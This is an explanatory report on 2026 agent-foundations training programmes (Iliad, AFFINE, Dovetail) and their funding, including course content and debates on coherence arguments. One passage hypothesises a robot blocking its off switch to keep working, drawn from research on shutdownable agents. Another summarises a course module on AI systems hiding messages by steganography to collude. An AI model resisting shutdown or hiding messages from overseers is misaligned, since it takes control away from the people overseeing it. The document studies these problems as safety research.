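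UDT has another difficulty, even if its defenders are right about the coin. Suppose the predictor instead uses a distant digit of $\pi$, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each outcome a probability of one half, so paying looks as good as before. But by the time the predictor asks for the money, the agent may have calculated that the digit is odd. The case in which the agent wins $10,000 is then mathematically impossible.

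The agent will pay only if it uses the probabilities it had before the calculation. If it goes back too far, to when it knew very little mathematics, it will follow a plan based on guesses it now knows were foolish, and if it doesn't go back far enough, it will refuse to pay. Logical induction provides probabilities for every stage of the agent's reasoning but does not identify the right stage to use. Researchers working on this problem therefore need to know both decision theory and the theory of limited reasoning.

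Starting probabilities can matter in the ordinary version too. The agent might have met a different predictor that pays $10,000 on heads to agents that would refuse to pay. If the agent had thought the two predictors equally likely, the possible rewards would cancel out and paying would just cost it $100. The agent may have had good reason to think one predictor more likely, but then the case for paying depends on those early beliefs being sensible.

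### Thirty-five people or a hundred and fifty

At a meeting of 35, a participant would need 17 hours to spend half an hour alone with each of the others, which is manageable over five days. With 150 people, it would take about 75 hours. The smaller group also has more knowledge in common. To discuss the version with the digit of $\pi$, everyone has to know roughly what UDT and logical induction are, and a speaker at a broader conference might spend most of a session explaining them.

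Gietelink Oldenziel gave another reason to value small groups in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*. He described a group that has solved three parts of a problem and is stuck on the fourth. The group can't yet answer the original question or build anything, so outsiders see no progress. Other specialists can recognise the three solutions and may be able to help with the fourth. Demski's theorems about self-modification are a fair example, since their value depends largely on whether someone can weaken the assumptions.

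But he also warned of "False Prophets", people who claim deep expertise but are frauds or on the wrong track. A small circle of specialists may be bad at noticing this if they all share the same mistake. The Berkeley conferences are better placed to catch it because they bring together the disciplines that Nora Ammann wanted in regular contact. A physicist or statistician there might ask why anyone should care about a predictor that tosses coins, and the specialists would have to give a good answer.

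The small meetings are also harder for newcomers to attend. Iliad offers help with travel and accommodation for its Berkeley conference to attendees who need it, while participants in Pittsburgh in 2025 had to pay these costs themselves or find someone else who would. When a local student asked about the 2026 meeting, doubting that they had anything to contribute, the organisers encouraged them to apply but warned that space was limited. With about 35 places, every beginner they admit takes the place of somebody who could have contributed more to the discussion.

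## Iliad's month-long course and research fellowships

In autumn 2025, Iliad advertised a planned six-week research residency with PIBBSS, the fellowship organisation now called PrincInt. In 2026 this plan grew into a taught course, the Iliad Intensive, and a research programme, the Iliad Fellowship.

### A residency that ends with a proposal

The residency was due to run from 5 January to 13 February 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* invited applications until 2 November from doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and from anyone with similar experience. Residents would receive $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Each would work with a mentor and finish with a detailed research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit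 to funders such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Iliad hoped to secure 6 to 24 months of further funding for each project.

A proposal is a more realistic goal than a paper for a six-week residency. Altair found at Dovetail that newcomers needed about three months to get up to speed, and a good mathematician may still be new to alignment. But aiming for a proposal also means that nobody could judge the residency when it ended, because its success would depend on whether a funder paid for the proposed work and what that work produced.

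The organisers listed 35 possible research areas and marked 20 as more developed, meaning that a resident might be able to join an existing team. By a rough count, 11 of the 35 belong to agent foundations, including selection theorems, embedded agency and tiling. Only two of those 11 were marked as more developed, compared with 18 of the other 24. Residents could often join existing work on how neural networks train, but would usually have had to start their own projects to study agents.

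Iliad later called the residency a pilot, which suggests that it went ahead. The number of residents, their projects and any funding they won are unconfirmed.

### Sixteen students in London

The first Iliad Fellowship, planned for June to August 2026 with PrincInt, was the residency's second round, renamed and doubled in length. The organisers explained in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* that people who had applied on the old form did not have to apply again. The Intensive, which was new, was meant for people who knew the necessary mathematics but not alignment, and those who did very well could go on to the Fellowship.

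The first Intensive took place at LISA in April 2026, with 16 students from 40 applicants. The organisers looked mainly for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and also considered research experience, general competence and motivation. They told one reader, who had taken courses in calculus and probability and studied linear algebra and real analysis independently, that this background would probably have been enough for April, but that later rounds might be more competitive.

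Students worked from 10am to 6pm, five days a week for four weeks. Breaks reduced this to about 6.5 hours of learning a day, which Iliad thinks is near the limit of how long most people can concentrate deeply. Each student received a fixed $5,000 towards travel and housing, plus lunch and dinner five days a week.

Iliad compares the course to ARENA, a programme that teaches the engineering side of alignment research, but says to expect more mathematics and less coding. On the day about reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, students could choose between ARENA's coding exercises and a theory problem sheet. Other days mixed lectures, reading, discussion and exercises. During the course, the organisers thought students seemed to like exercises, coding and a change of activity.

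### Six courses and five fellowships

Iliad first planned an Intensive every two months. By the autumn it had scheduled one every month, and had added three more groups of fellows because it expects powerful AI soon and had enough good applicants.

| Programme | Dates | Length | Place | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April Intensive | April 2026 | 4 weeks | London | $5,000 |
| June Intensive | 6 June to 3 July | 4 weeks | London | $5,000 |
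| August Intensive | 10 to 28 August | 3 weeks | Berkeley | $5,000 |
| September Intensive | 7 September to 2 October | 4 weeks | London | $5,000 |
| October Intensive | 5 to 30 October | 4 weeks | Berkeley | $5,000 |
| November Intensive | 2 to 27 November | 4 weeks | London | $5,000 |
| Summer Fellowship | June to August | 3 months | London | Unconfirmed |
| Fall Fellowship | 7 September to 4 December | 3 months | London | $6,000 a month |
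| October Fellowship | From 5 October | 11 weeks | San Francisco Bay Area or London | $6,000 a month |
| November Fellowship | 2 November to 5 February 2027 | 14 weeks | San Francisco Bay Area or London | $6,000 a month |
| December Fellowship | 1 December to 5 March 2027 | 14 weeks | San Francisco Bay Area or London | $6,000 a month |

The table's entries after April come from announcements, mainly *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* and a later notice adding the last three fellowships. According to these, the September Intensive ended on 2 October and the October one has just begun. Applications for the December Fellowship are open until 19 October.

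The August course was shorter because it directly followed the ILIAD conference at the same venue. In London, Iliad scheduled the courses to overlap with the Fellowship so fellows could drop in on lectures.

The April course had 16 students, the only precise figure for the size of any group. During that course, the organisers said later courses might have up to 30 if enough promising people applied and the office had room. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing for the autumn courses, *Iliad Intensive*, gives around 35. AI wrote the description, so the number may be unreliable, but it fits the organisers' plans.

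The Fellowship has kept most of the residency's design. According to *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026), fellows still work with a mentor towards a research proposal and still need doctoral-level research experience. Iliad wants the sort of person who would have a doctorate or be working on one, but doesn't require the degree. The extra time should help newcomers, who may need most of it to get up to speed.

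As of early October 2026, the number of fellows, their names, their projects and any follow-on funding are unconfirmed. The missing information matters most for the summer group, which should have finished in August. However, funders may take months to answer a proposal, so it would be premature to conclude that the summer fellows had failed.

### Nineteen days of material

The teaching is much better documented. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026), published on 11 May, provides the materials the April students used, including lecture notes and mathematical exercises with solutions. About 20 people contributed to the materials, which include 19 modules, each designed for one day, and a guide to the prerequisites.

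| Cluster | Modules | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | Introduction; methods in use at AI companies; reward learning |
| Learning | 5 | Learning in principle; puzzles of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; data attribution |
| Abstractions, representations and interpretability | 4 | Engineering; mechanistic interpretability; computational mechanics; natural latents |
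| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; idealised agency; agent foundations; world models |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | Debate; hidden messages and backdoors; worst-case interpretability |

The alignment cluster separates the problem of choosing how an AI system should behave from the problem of making it behave that way. The module on reward learning examines one common answer to the first problem, which is to infer what people want from their choices between pairs of answers. It works if people are "Boltzmann rational", meaning that they make mistakes, but fewer when the difference matters more. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the values of two answers to a person, the chance of choosing A is

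$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, a learner can infer that A is worth about one unit more than B. But this inference goes wrong if the person chose A because it was flattering. The learner then treats flattery as valuable, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

The learning cluster starts with three barriers that any powerful learner has to overcome. It must be able to express the truth, distinguish it from noise using limited data, and find it in a reasonable time. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, overcomes the first two. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for most. It fails at the third because no computer could carry out the calculation. Neural networks seem to do well at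 all three, and nobody has a satisfying explanation of why. The rest of the cluster covers attempts to explain it, including singular learning theory, and ends with data attribution, which studies how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted for more or less.

The next cluster covers what goes on inside trained models. After a day of engineering, students study mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what each part of a network does, and then discuss the main criticisms of it. For computational mechanics, they design their own random processes and go through the evidence from transformers. On the abstractions day, they learn the theory of natural latents, along with condensation, a related framework for how a world model divides into separate concepts.

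The final cluster deals with guarantees, and often with reasons why people can't have them. One result concerns steganography, or hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. If the hiding is to be perfect, the sender and receiver must share a secret key with at least as much entropy as the message:

$$H(M) \le H(K).$$

A random 20-bit message needs at least 20 bits of shared secret randomness. This limits two AI systems that might try to collude, but it is less reassuring than it looks because other schemes can hide messages well enough that no observer with realistic computing power would detect them. The course covers those schemes too.

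### One day on agent foundations

Four of the 19 modules are about agency, and one of those is specifically about agent foundations. Iliad originally planned 20 modules, including five on agency, but before release it moved reward learning to the alignment cluster and dropped a separate survey of the field.

The main module on agent foundations takes up one of the course's 19 days, or about 5%, which probably understates the subject's place in the course. The modules on idealised agency, world models and natural latents also cover questions that agent foundations researchers work on. With the main module, they take up four days, or 21% of the material, which is close to the subject's apparent share of the ILIAD conferences.

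The module on idealised agency begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff's approach from prediction to action. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Students prove that its predictions approach the truth for the actions it takes, but not necessarily for those it never tries. They also prove that it learns to do well wherever such learning is possible. In the second half of the day, they study which assumptions about preferences allow us to describe an agent as maximising expected utility, and what happens when each one is dropped.

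The agent foundations module then covers roughly six topics:

- coherence arguments, which try to show that a capable agent must have consistent preferences, and the related complete class theorem
- Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates for self-modification
- tiling
- logical induction
- functional and updateless decision theory
- the thermodynamics of optimisation

About 6.5 hours of teaching allows a little over an hour for each topic. That is enough to see why an agent can't simply prove its own proof system trustworthy, but hardly enough to read a paper on how it might get around this. The Intensive can help someone decide whether to spend the six weeks that Dovetail thinks newcomers need, and it can give a statistician or an interpretability researcher some idea of what the specialists are doing.

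Few introductions to the subject existed before these notes. In the 2023 dialogue about the field, MacDermott complained that it had no introduction an academic could respectably cite, and the notes come closer to being one than a list of forum posts does. Someone from Dovetail commented that they had put the notes on the recommended reading list for its newest fellowship, and that people "really liked it". Since Lang and colleagues published the notes in May, the comment also suggests that Dovetail's summer round went ahead.

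According to Iliad, April's participants liked the course overall and would recommend it, and most thought they could hardly have learned the same things elsewhere. They also complained about the teaching, which was not always as good as the organisers wanted, and some were not convinced by the choice of topics. The teaching was probably uneven because so many people prepared different days. The organisers did not publish ratings, so it is hard to tell how many of the 16 students were unhappy, or whether they wanted more agent foundations or less.

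### Must a capable agent maximise utility?

The material's first topic in agent foundations, coherence arguments, caused a dispute in the comments. These arguments start from what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay $1 to swap any drink for one it prefers. It has tea. A trader offers juice for the tea, then coffee for the juice, then tea for the coffee. The agent accepts every trade and ends up with the tea it started with, $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

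No utility function can describe these preferences, because tea would have to score higher than coffee, coffee higher than juice, and juice higher than tea. The agent has also followed what decision theorists call a dominated strategy, since it would have been better off refusing every trade. The course notes conclude, much more generally, that any agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies "must behave as if it has consistent preferences representable by a utility function".

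If this were true, we could predict a great deal about machines that nobody has built. A very capable agent would presumably not give money away for nothing, so we could infer that it would maximise some utility function even if we knew nothing else about it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the claim is false. He had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that people in AI safety kept referring to theorems of this kind that don't exist. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did prove a related theorem in the 1940s, which shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. One axiom, transitivity, rules out cycles like the one with the drinks. Another, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. But the theorem doesn't involve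 losing money. Connecting it with losses requires showing that an agent that violates an axiom will follow a dominated strategy, and Thornley points out that the arguments for this are not theorems.

He thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has job offers in Paris and Rome and prefers neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding $500 to the Paris offer would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, because the two lives are too different for $500 to decide between them. No utility function fits this pattern. If Paris and Rome had the same score, Paris with the bonus would score higher, so the person would prefer it. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe such preferences as ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue that decision theory should offer guidance to people who have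 them.

These people can be money-pumped too. Someone with the Paris job and the $500 bonus swaps them for the Rome job, since they don't prefer either option. For the same reason, they then swap the Rome job for the Paris job without the bonus. They now have the job they started with and $500 less.

Thornley answers that they could make it a rule never to take an option worse than one they have already given up. After the first swap, Paris without the bonus is worse than the offer they gave up, so they refuse the second swap and stay with Rome. Rome is no worse than what they had at the start, so they avoid the sure loss and still have no preference between the two cities.

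A person who refuses to leave Rome doesn't necessarily prefer it. Someone who had started with the Rome offer and had never turned down a bonus could follow the same rule and move to Paris. Their choice between the same two jobs depends on what they gave up earlier, so no fixed scores for the jobs can account for it. A utility function could score whole histories, including past offers, but then the claim that the person maximises utility would be trivial, because it would be true even of a rock.

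The complete class theorem, which the course covers, does not close this gap. The theorem is roughly that any way of making decisions that is not dominated by another maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that every outcome has a single score, so it can't show that an agent must score outcomes this way.

One commenter on Thornley's original post, *There are no coherence theorems*, called the title plainly wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness. The commenter argued that the theorems the post discusses are real and do apply to agents that are coherent in a certain sense. Others have argued that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit to plans that make their preferences complete. Thornley replies that this argument covers only agents that look no further than the next trade. In the dispute over the course, he cited Vanessa Kosoy's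 opinion that the notes' version of the argument is a "weak man", meaning that better versions exist.

The reply under the Iliad post accepted his point as "true and important" but defended the conclusion differently. On this view, people find coherence arguments convincing because the axioms seem right for the tasks they care about. A company that wants more profit can rank any two outcomes. Coefficient Giving aims for the highest expected impact per dollar in its grants, so its goal is already an expected utility. An agent that does such jobs well will look like a utility maximiser, whether or not anyone could pump money out of it.

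That is a reasonable prediction about what people will ask AI systems to do, but it is weaker than the claim in the notes. If an agent has complete preferences because its designers gave it a goal of that kind, they could have given it a different goal. The module on idealised agency seems to allow for this, since it covers what follows from dropping each axiom and distinguishes those results from stronger claims about coherence.

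Thornley cares about the difference because he wants to build agents that don't resist being switched off. He thinks MIRI failed to design one partly because its researchers assumed that preferences had to be complete. An agent with complete preferences will usually care whether somebody presses its off button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time.

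Suppose a warehouse robot packs 10 boxes if its owners stop it after one day and 20 if they let it run for two, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the robot spent some of its time blocking the off switch, it would pack one fewer box in either case, but the chance of a second day would rise to 90%.

| | Boxes if stopped after one day | Boxes if it runs for two | Expected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
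| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Block the switch | 9 | 19 | 18 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of boxes will block the switch. Thornley's robot compares 10 boxes with 9 and 20 with 19, so it leaves the switch alone. It still prefers more boxes to fewer within any given length of time, so it has a reason to work hard.

The reply asked Thornley for concrete examples of such agents doing well at real tasks while remaining easy to shut down. The warehouse is an easy case, because the robot can do useful work on either day. But many jobs are worth little until finished, and an agent that ignores its chances of running longer would seem to have little reason to prevent a breakdown halfway through.

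## The AFFINE seminar near Prague

Thirty people spent a month at the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar in spring 2026. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.) The seminar was due to run from 28 April to 28 May in a chateau at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside near Prague. The organisers did not expect participants to produce any research. They wanted them to teach each other, whereas Iliad's course gives its students a month of prepared lessons.

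### Thirty people in a chateau

Mateusz Bagiński created AFFINE. He studied cognitive science, worked as a programmer, and was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years at MIRI. AFFINE's original proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), made him responsible for the programme and for choosing participants. His colleagues included Sofie Meyer, a cognitive neuroscientist who would look after participants' wellbeing; Attila Ujvari, who runs a residence for AI safety researchers in Blackpool; and plex, who uses only that name and has built much of the AI safety community's infrastructure. By the summer the core team consisted of Bagiński, Julia Persson and Noa "Ouro" Hölzer, who has worked with the research group Orthogonal.

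Applicants filled in a form and had an interview. The organisers wanted people with a high level of technical skill, in a broad sense that included philosophers, company founders and science communicators as well as mathematicians. Participants also had to be decent team players who would try to save the world if they thought human extinction was likely. They did not need to know anything about AI safety. Attendance, food and accommodation were free.

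Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who later became one of the mentors, disliked two of these criteria. He thought that choosing team players might exclude some of the most interesting scientists, and that people who want to save the world tend to be worse at open-ended theory. He would have looked for clear thinking instead. In reply, plex said he wanted to keep out only people who were recklessly disruptive or too overconfident to listen, and that selfish reasons for averting a catastrophe were fine. But he thought the seminar would lack momentum unless nearly everyone took the danger seriously. The 2023 dialogue about the field had prompted a similar disagreement among its contributors and readers over researchers who enjoy the puzzles of agency for their own sake.

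So many people applied that AFFINE opened an online program. Remote participants could watch the main talks and join discussions, for perhaps five to ten hours a week, but did not get mentored projects. The number of applicants and the size of the online group are unconfirmed.

AFFINE named twelve mentors in its call for applications, including Abram Demski and Elliott Thornley. Only five of them, including Demski but not Thornley, are among the 19 listed in the retrospective AFFINE published about a month after the seminar. The later list adds Ngo, Vanessa Kosoy and several others, so participants seem to have had plenty of expert help, though not always from the people they had expected. Some mentors attended only part of the seminar, and at least one spoke by video.

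### What they talked about

Planned talks and workshops took up four days a week, and participants ran their own sessions on another two. In their retrospective, the organisers describe a composite day drawn from different people's experiences. It begins with breakfast and conversation in the common room. Ihor Kendiukhov then gives a talk on problems with expected utility theory, and Demski gives one remotely on the varieties of Goodhart's law. In the afternoon, the participant plays volleyball and talks privately with a mentor about research methods. After dinner, they argue at a whiteboard instead of reading papers as planned, and the day ends with odd chess variants.

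Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start optimising for it. Suppose an employer tests 10,000 applicants, and each score is the sum of ability and luck, which vary by the same amount. On average, an applicant who scores four points above the mean gets two of those points from ability and two from luck, so an employer who hires the top scorer will usually be disappointed. The problem is worse if one applicant has stolen the answers, because the thief may well get the top score and be hired.

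Quantilizers, another topic of the day, are a proposed remedy. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of ordinary options and does not insist on the very best. If a fraction $p$ of all the options are secretly bad, then

$$\Pr(\text{bad choice}) \le \frac{p}{q}.$$

If one of 10,000 applicants is a thief and the employer chooses at random from the top 1% on the test, the chance of hiring the thief is at most 1%. But the new employee will probably have scored lower than the best honest applicant.

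Someone at the seminar also offered to explain geometric rationality, which concerns agents that average possible outcomes by multiplying them instead of adding them. For example, a gambler might bet repeatedly at even odds on a coin that lands the right way 60% of the time. Staking everything on each toss maximises the gambler's average wealth, but almost certainly leads to ruin within ten tosses. Maximising the geometric average means staking 20% of the remaining money each time.

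All of these are established topics in agent foundations. What was unusual about AFFINE was how people were supposed to learn them.

### Learning by teaching

The organisers listed topics that might matter for aligning a superintelligence. A participant would choose one, read and think about it, discuss it with mentors and other participants, and then teach it to someone else, preferably one-on-one. An app collected reading material and let people announce which topics they could explain, so anyone who wanted to learn about quantilizers, for example, could find a tutor and arrange a time.

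This system partly solved a shortage of good mentors. The organisers also thought that having one mentor in charge of each participant discouraged independence, and that teaching forces people to reorganise what they know. Altair values explainers at Dovetail for much the same reason.

The original plan was more rigid: participants would have mixed freely in the first week and then settled into "pods" of three to five. Linda Linsefors, an experienced organiser of AI safety events, thought stable pods were a mistake, and plex largely agreed. He argued that fixed groups make sense for people doing a project together, but that people mainly absorbing existing knowledge gain more by moving around and tutoring someone new. The retrospective describes the app and does not mention pods, so the seminar seems to have adopted his approach.

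The organisers also wanted participants to look for new frames, the concepts people use to state a problem. For example, the textbook definition of an agent includes rocks, and someone who accepted it could spend years proving theorems before noticing this.

AFFINE looks for better frames by starting with the hardest part of the problem. allai.events' *Research Talks* (2026) summarises the approach in its notice for a talk by Ouro in Finland that July. The approach is to ask what properties future AI systems should have, and to break this down into questions about agency, reasoning, self-modification and optimisation. Most safety researchers instead study current models and hope that what they learn will apply to later ones. According to the notice, this is a concern because alignment probably has to work the first time, on systems that may be different in kind.

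AFFINE's participants were meant to ask whether anyone had posed the right problem. By contrast, Iliad's students follow a set syllabus with exercises and solutions, and Dovetail's fellows often start with a theorem to extend.

The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned. Participants did not believe this, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and produce it. One participant recalls a compulsory session halfway through the month at which the organisers told everyone to stop, because people were focusing far too much on producing something presentable. The organisers eventually found it best to tell participants outright that they were there for ambitious theory and should not attempt anything on which they could make much progress in a month.

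The participants had some reason to suspect that they were being judged. The call for applications said that about ten of them might go on to a funded year-long fellowship, and that the organisers would choose the fellows partly for how well they collaborated.

### The argument for time without results

In their retrospective, the organisers make a case for this kind of programme that goes roughly as follows:

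1. Nobody has stated the central problems of alignment satisfactorily, because our concepts of mind, values and purpose are not good enough.
2. In such a field, the only reliable way to get clear results quickly is to accept an existing frame before anyone knows whether it is right.
3. Funders, and the people who confer status, reward clear results, and most training programmes want them within months.
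4. Capable newcomers therefore end up on problems that are easier to state but matter less, unless someone gives them time to be confused.

Few people in agent foundations would dispute the claim about missing concepts. Altair, who runs a much more conventional programme, also calls the field pre-paradigmatic. On incentives, Lucius Bushnaq, who supported the proposal, wrote that graduates of MATS, the large training programme, often seemed not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Kaarel Hänni was harsher, saying that most other programmes train coders for AI companies and produce conference papers. Neither gave figures, and both later became mentors at AFFINE.

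The claim about quick results fits Santiago Cifuentes's paper at Dovetail, which started from other people's definitions. But the paper also gives reason to doubt the conclusion, because his odd result about agents that see nothing drew attention to how he had defined goals. Working on a precise problem can therefore help someone discover flaws in a frame that they might never have noticed if they had only discussed the definition at a whiteboard.

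Demski told the organisers that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for him and that he could now "just keep going and keep making progress". The organisers expect AI systems to keep improving fastest at tasks where success is easy to check, such as coding and technical mathematics. If developers leave alignment research to these systems, they argue, there will be a shortage of people who can tell whether the systems are working on the right questions, because it is hard to evaluate work you could not have done yourself.

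This seems a good reason for people to practise choosing problems as well as solving them. But it depends on AI remaining comparatively bad at choosing them, which may not happen. Even if it does, no one has yet shown that a month of unstructured thinking teaches the skill.

Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, doubted that the organisers knew how. He had struggled most to get people to try seriously. They would switch to some tractable side issue, or go off to study linear algebra, which may be hard but has a clear path. He thought the proposal left out what mental skills people needed and how to teach them, though he still expected the project to do some good. Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about the problem and would put a lot of effort into teaching those skills, but did not expect most participants to acquire them. He thought understanding earlier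 work was a good start because it shows which lines of thought fail and why. Mayer, too, became a mentor.

### Insight and the appearance of insight

A more serious difficulty is that insight is hard to tell from the feeling of insight when nobody has to produce anything. Thirty clever people who spend a month together in beautiful surroundings will probably feel that they understand things better, whether or not they do. Theorems can be checked and experiments can fail, but a new way of looking at a problem can survive for years because nobody has tried to use it. Gietelink Oldenziel's warning about "False Prophets" applies to this sort of work more than to any other in the field.

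When Benson-Tilsen recommended the project to donors, he worried that participants who had to present their learning to each other would start working for the presentation, another case of Goodhart's law. He suggested giving full credit to someone who had thought about a basic question for weeks and could explain why the obvious answers were unsatisfactory. But he also wanted participants who understood that a plausible idea may be wrong, and that they would probably not find out unless they tried to refute it. Nobody can yet test ideas on a superintelligence, so researchers have to create their own feedback by reasoning.

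The organisers most wanted participants to hold the whole problem in mind and think freely about it. They admit in the retrospective that they can't measure this, but they believe it happened, citing the number of whiteboards that people filled and refilled. This is evidence that participants were active, but people who were confidently mistaken would also have filled whiteboards.

Peer teaching is a better answer, because a tutor who doesn't understand Löb's theorem will soon get stuck. But it mainly tests whether people have understood existing ideas. If two participants share a new and mistaken frame, explaining it to each other may only make them more confident in it. For a future seminar, the organisers plan workshops on "builder-breaker", an exercise in which one person proposes a solution and another looks for how it could fail. This exercise comes closest to the feedback Benson-Tilsen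 had in mind. An outside researcher could also ask participants before and after the month why particular proposals don't work, and compare the answers without requiring anyone to write a paper.

### What participants reported

AFFINE surveyed the participants about a month after they left.

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Would you recommend AFFINE? | 9.1 out of 10 |
| Effect on your model of the alignment problem | 8.6 out of 10 |
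| Long-term effect on your productivity | 8 out of 10 |
| Long-term effect on your mental state | 8.1 out of 10 |
| People from the seminar you are still in contact with | 7.3 |

The participants also reported that they had followed through on most of the plans they made there. The organisers say that the numbers "don't matter", and then that theirs are really good, but they don't say how many people replied. The figures are good evidence that people enjoyed the month and made friends who might read their drafts, which is useful in a field where many people work alone. They are much weaker evidence that the seminar helped with alignment, because a large effect on someone's model of the problem need not be an improvement, and one month is too soon to judge a long-term effect.

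Sean Herrington, a participant, thought AFFINE had a higher concentration of people with interesting views on alignment than anywhere else he had been. He had spent a month at Lighthaven, where the ILIAD conferences take place, and had worked at LISA, where Iliad teaches its London courses. His comment comes from a testimonial, and AFFINE chose which testimonials to publish.

Some participants wanted to work on governance or public communication rather than research. The organisers at first considered this a flaw in a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants said the seminar had been much more useful to them than governance events. Someone who advises politicians may benefit from knowing why researchers consider the problem unsolved, and may then be less likely to think that one technical advance has solved it. AFFINE now wants to include such people deliberately.

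The organisers say they "messed up a bunch". Their mission was not clear enough from the start, and the curriculum should have begun more deliberately with the hard problems and the ways existing models fall short. They scheduled too much and want to leave more time for whiteboards. They also plan to organise the reading better, improve how the app matches tutors with learners, and give each participant a regular mentor, which would partly bring back the arrangement they had tried to avoid.

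Little is publicly known about what the thirty participants did next. One of them, Stefano Zuffi, who has a master's degree in logic from Amsterdam, decided at AFFINE to map the arguments about AI risk, showing what each one assumes and how they are connected. He keeps the map in a note-taking program and intends to turn it into a website. He is also working on what "simplicity" means for neural networks. Any papers, jobs or new organisations that came out of the seminar are unconfirmed. The organisers had said beforehand that they would not be surprised if nobody produced promising research, even in the full year, but that they would consider the project a disappointment if it failed to produce people with a deep understanding of the problem.

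### Plans for January and beyond

The year-long fellowship, for about ten people, was supposed to follow the seminar directly. Benson-Tilsen had urged donors to fund both because he thought that learning to approach alignment probably takes several years and that much of the seminar's benefit might be lost without the fellowship. A private funder covered the seminar, but by the summer the fellowship was still only a plan.

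AFFINE then described a second seminar as "scheduled for January" 2027, while the retrospective says it could happen as early as the end of 2026. The organisers still want to run a longer fellowship and perhaps a research retreat. Their long-term aim is a permanent hub for starting and supporting several research organisations. They were talking to PIBBSS, which was interested in working with them. The organisers also intended to study John Wentworth's teaching at MATS and MIRI's old workshops before designing the next programme.

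As of early October 2026, the second seminar's dates, venue and participants are unconfirmed, and so are the opening dates of the fellowship and the hub. The first seminar was open for applications by February for a late April start, so a January seminar would need to open applications soon.

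## Who funds these programmes and on what terms

These programmes charge participants little or nothing and often pay them, so they depend on a few donors and public bodies. AFFINE's organisers still had to raise the money for their January seminar when they announced it. The funders of the ILIAD conferences of 2024 and 2026, the meetings at Carnegie Mellon, and the courses and fellowships that Iliad added in 2026 are unconfirmed. Iliad's costs must be large, since the allowances for April's 16 students alone came to $80,000 and each autumn fellow costs $18,000 over three months.

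### Dovetail's move from private to public money

Altair started Dovetail's fellowship with $60,000 from LTFF, which lets an individual with no institution behind them try something out. ARIA's grants can be much larger. In January 2025, it invited proposals on "Mathematics for Safe AI", offering each project £10,000 to £500,000 over up to two years. ARIA believes that testing alone won't be enough to certify very powerful AI, because such systems may find situations beyond human experience. It sees mathematical proof as a promising and neglected alternative, and wants researchers to start building the models of the world that such proofs would need. Dovetail's interest in world models fits this aim well, though it doesn't try to prove that particular systems are safe.

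The terms also suited a small group with a short record. Applicants answered five questions in no more than three pages, which ARIA hoped would take them two or three hours. ARIA said it cared more about their idea and motivation than about their CVs. It also preferred projects that other funders neglected, so a lack of money from elsewhere counted in an applicant's favour. Field-building and criticism of ARIA's own assumptions were both eligible. By default, grantees have to publish their results openly, which is a small burden for a theorist.

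ARIA expected to fund about ten projects and now lists 15. Besides Dovetail, they include Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning agents and a project at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks. Many of the others are about checking software or hardware.

The list doesn't show what each project received, but ARIA publishes its larger awards every quarter. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists three awards in this area from June 2025, and ARIA signed ten more by early September. The 13 awards total about £4.4 million, and each is between £87,889 and £499,977. ARIA (2024) had planned to spend £5 million.

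Dovetail is not named in any of the 13 grants. The closest match is a 12-month grant of £299,760, signed on 12 August 2025 with an individual whose name ARIA withholds. It would run out in mid-August 2026, when Dovetail's fellows had to finish, and would cover six full-time fellows for a year at the 2025 rate, with about £84,000 left for the leaders and other costs. But the individual could be another researcher on the list, and Dovetail's grant could be one of the three that went to Ashgro, a company that handles money for AI safety projects. The size of Dovetail's grant is unconfirmed.

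Dovetail preferred people based in the UK in 2025 and could accept only them in 2026. The reason may be ARIA's rule that most of a project's spending and staff time should be in the UK, since too much of the earlier spending may have gone abroad. For example, a project that had spent two thirds of its budget, with only 40% of that in the UK, would have to spend at least 70% of the remainder there to reach half overall. Dovetail has not published the figures that would confirm this explanation.

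ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), which covers January to March, includes no new award to Dovetail or Iliad. Timaeus received another £186,017 for six months from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

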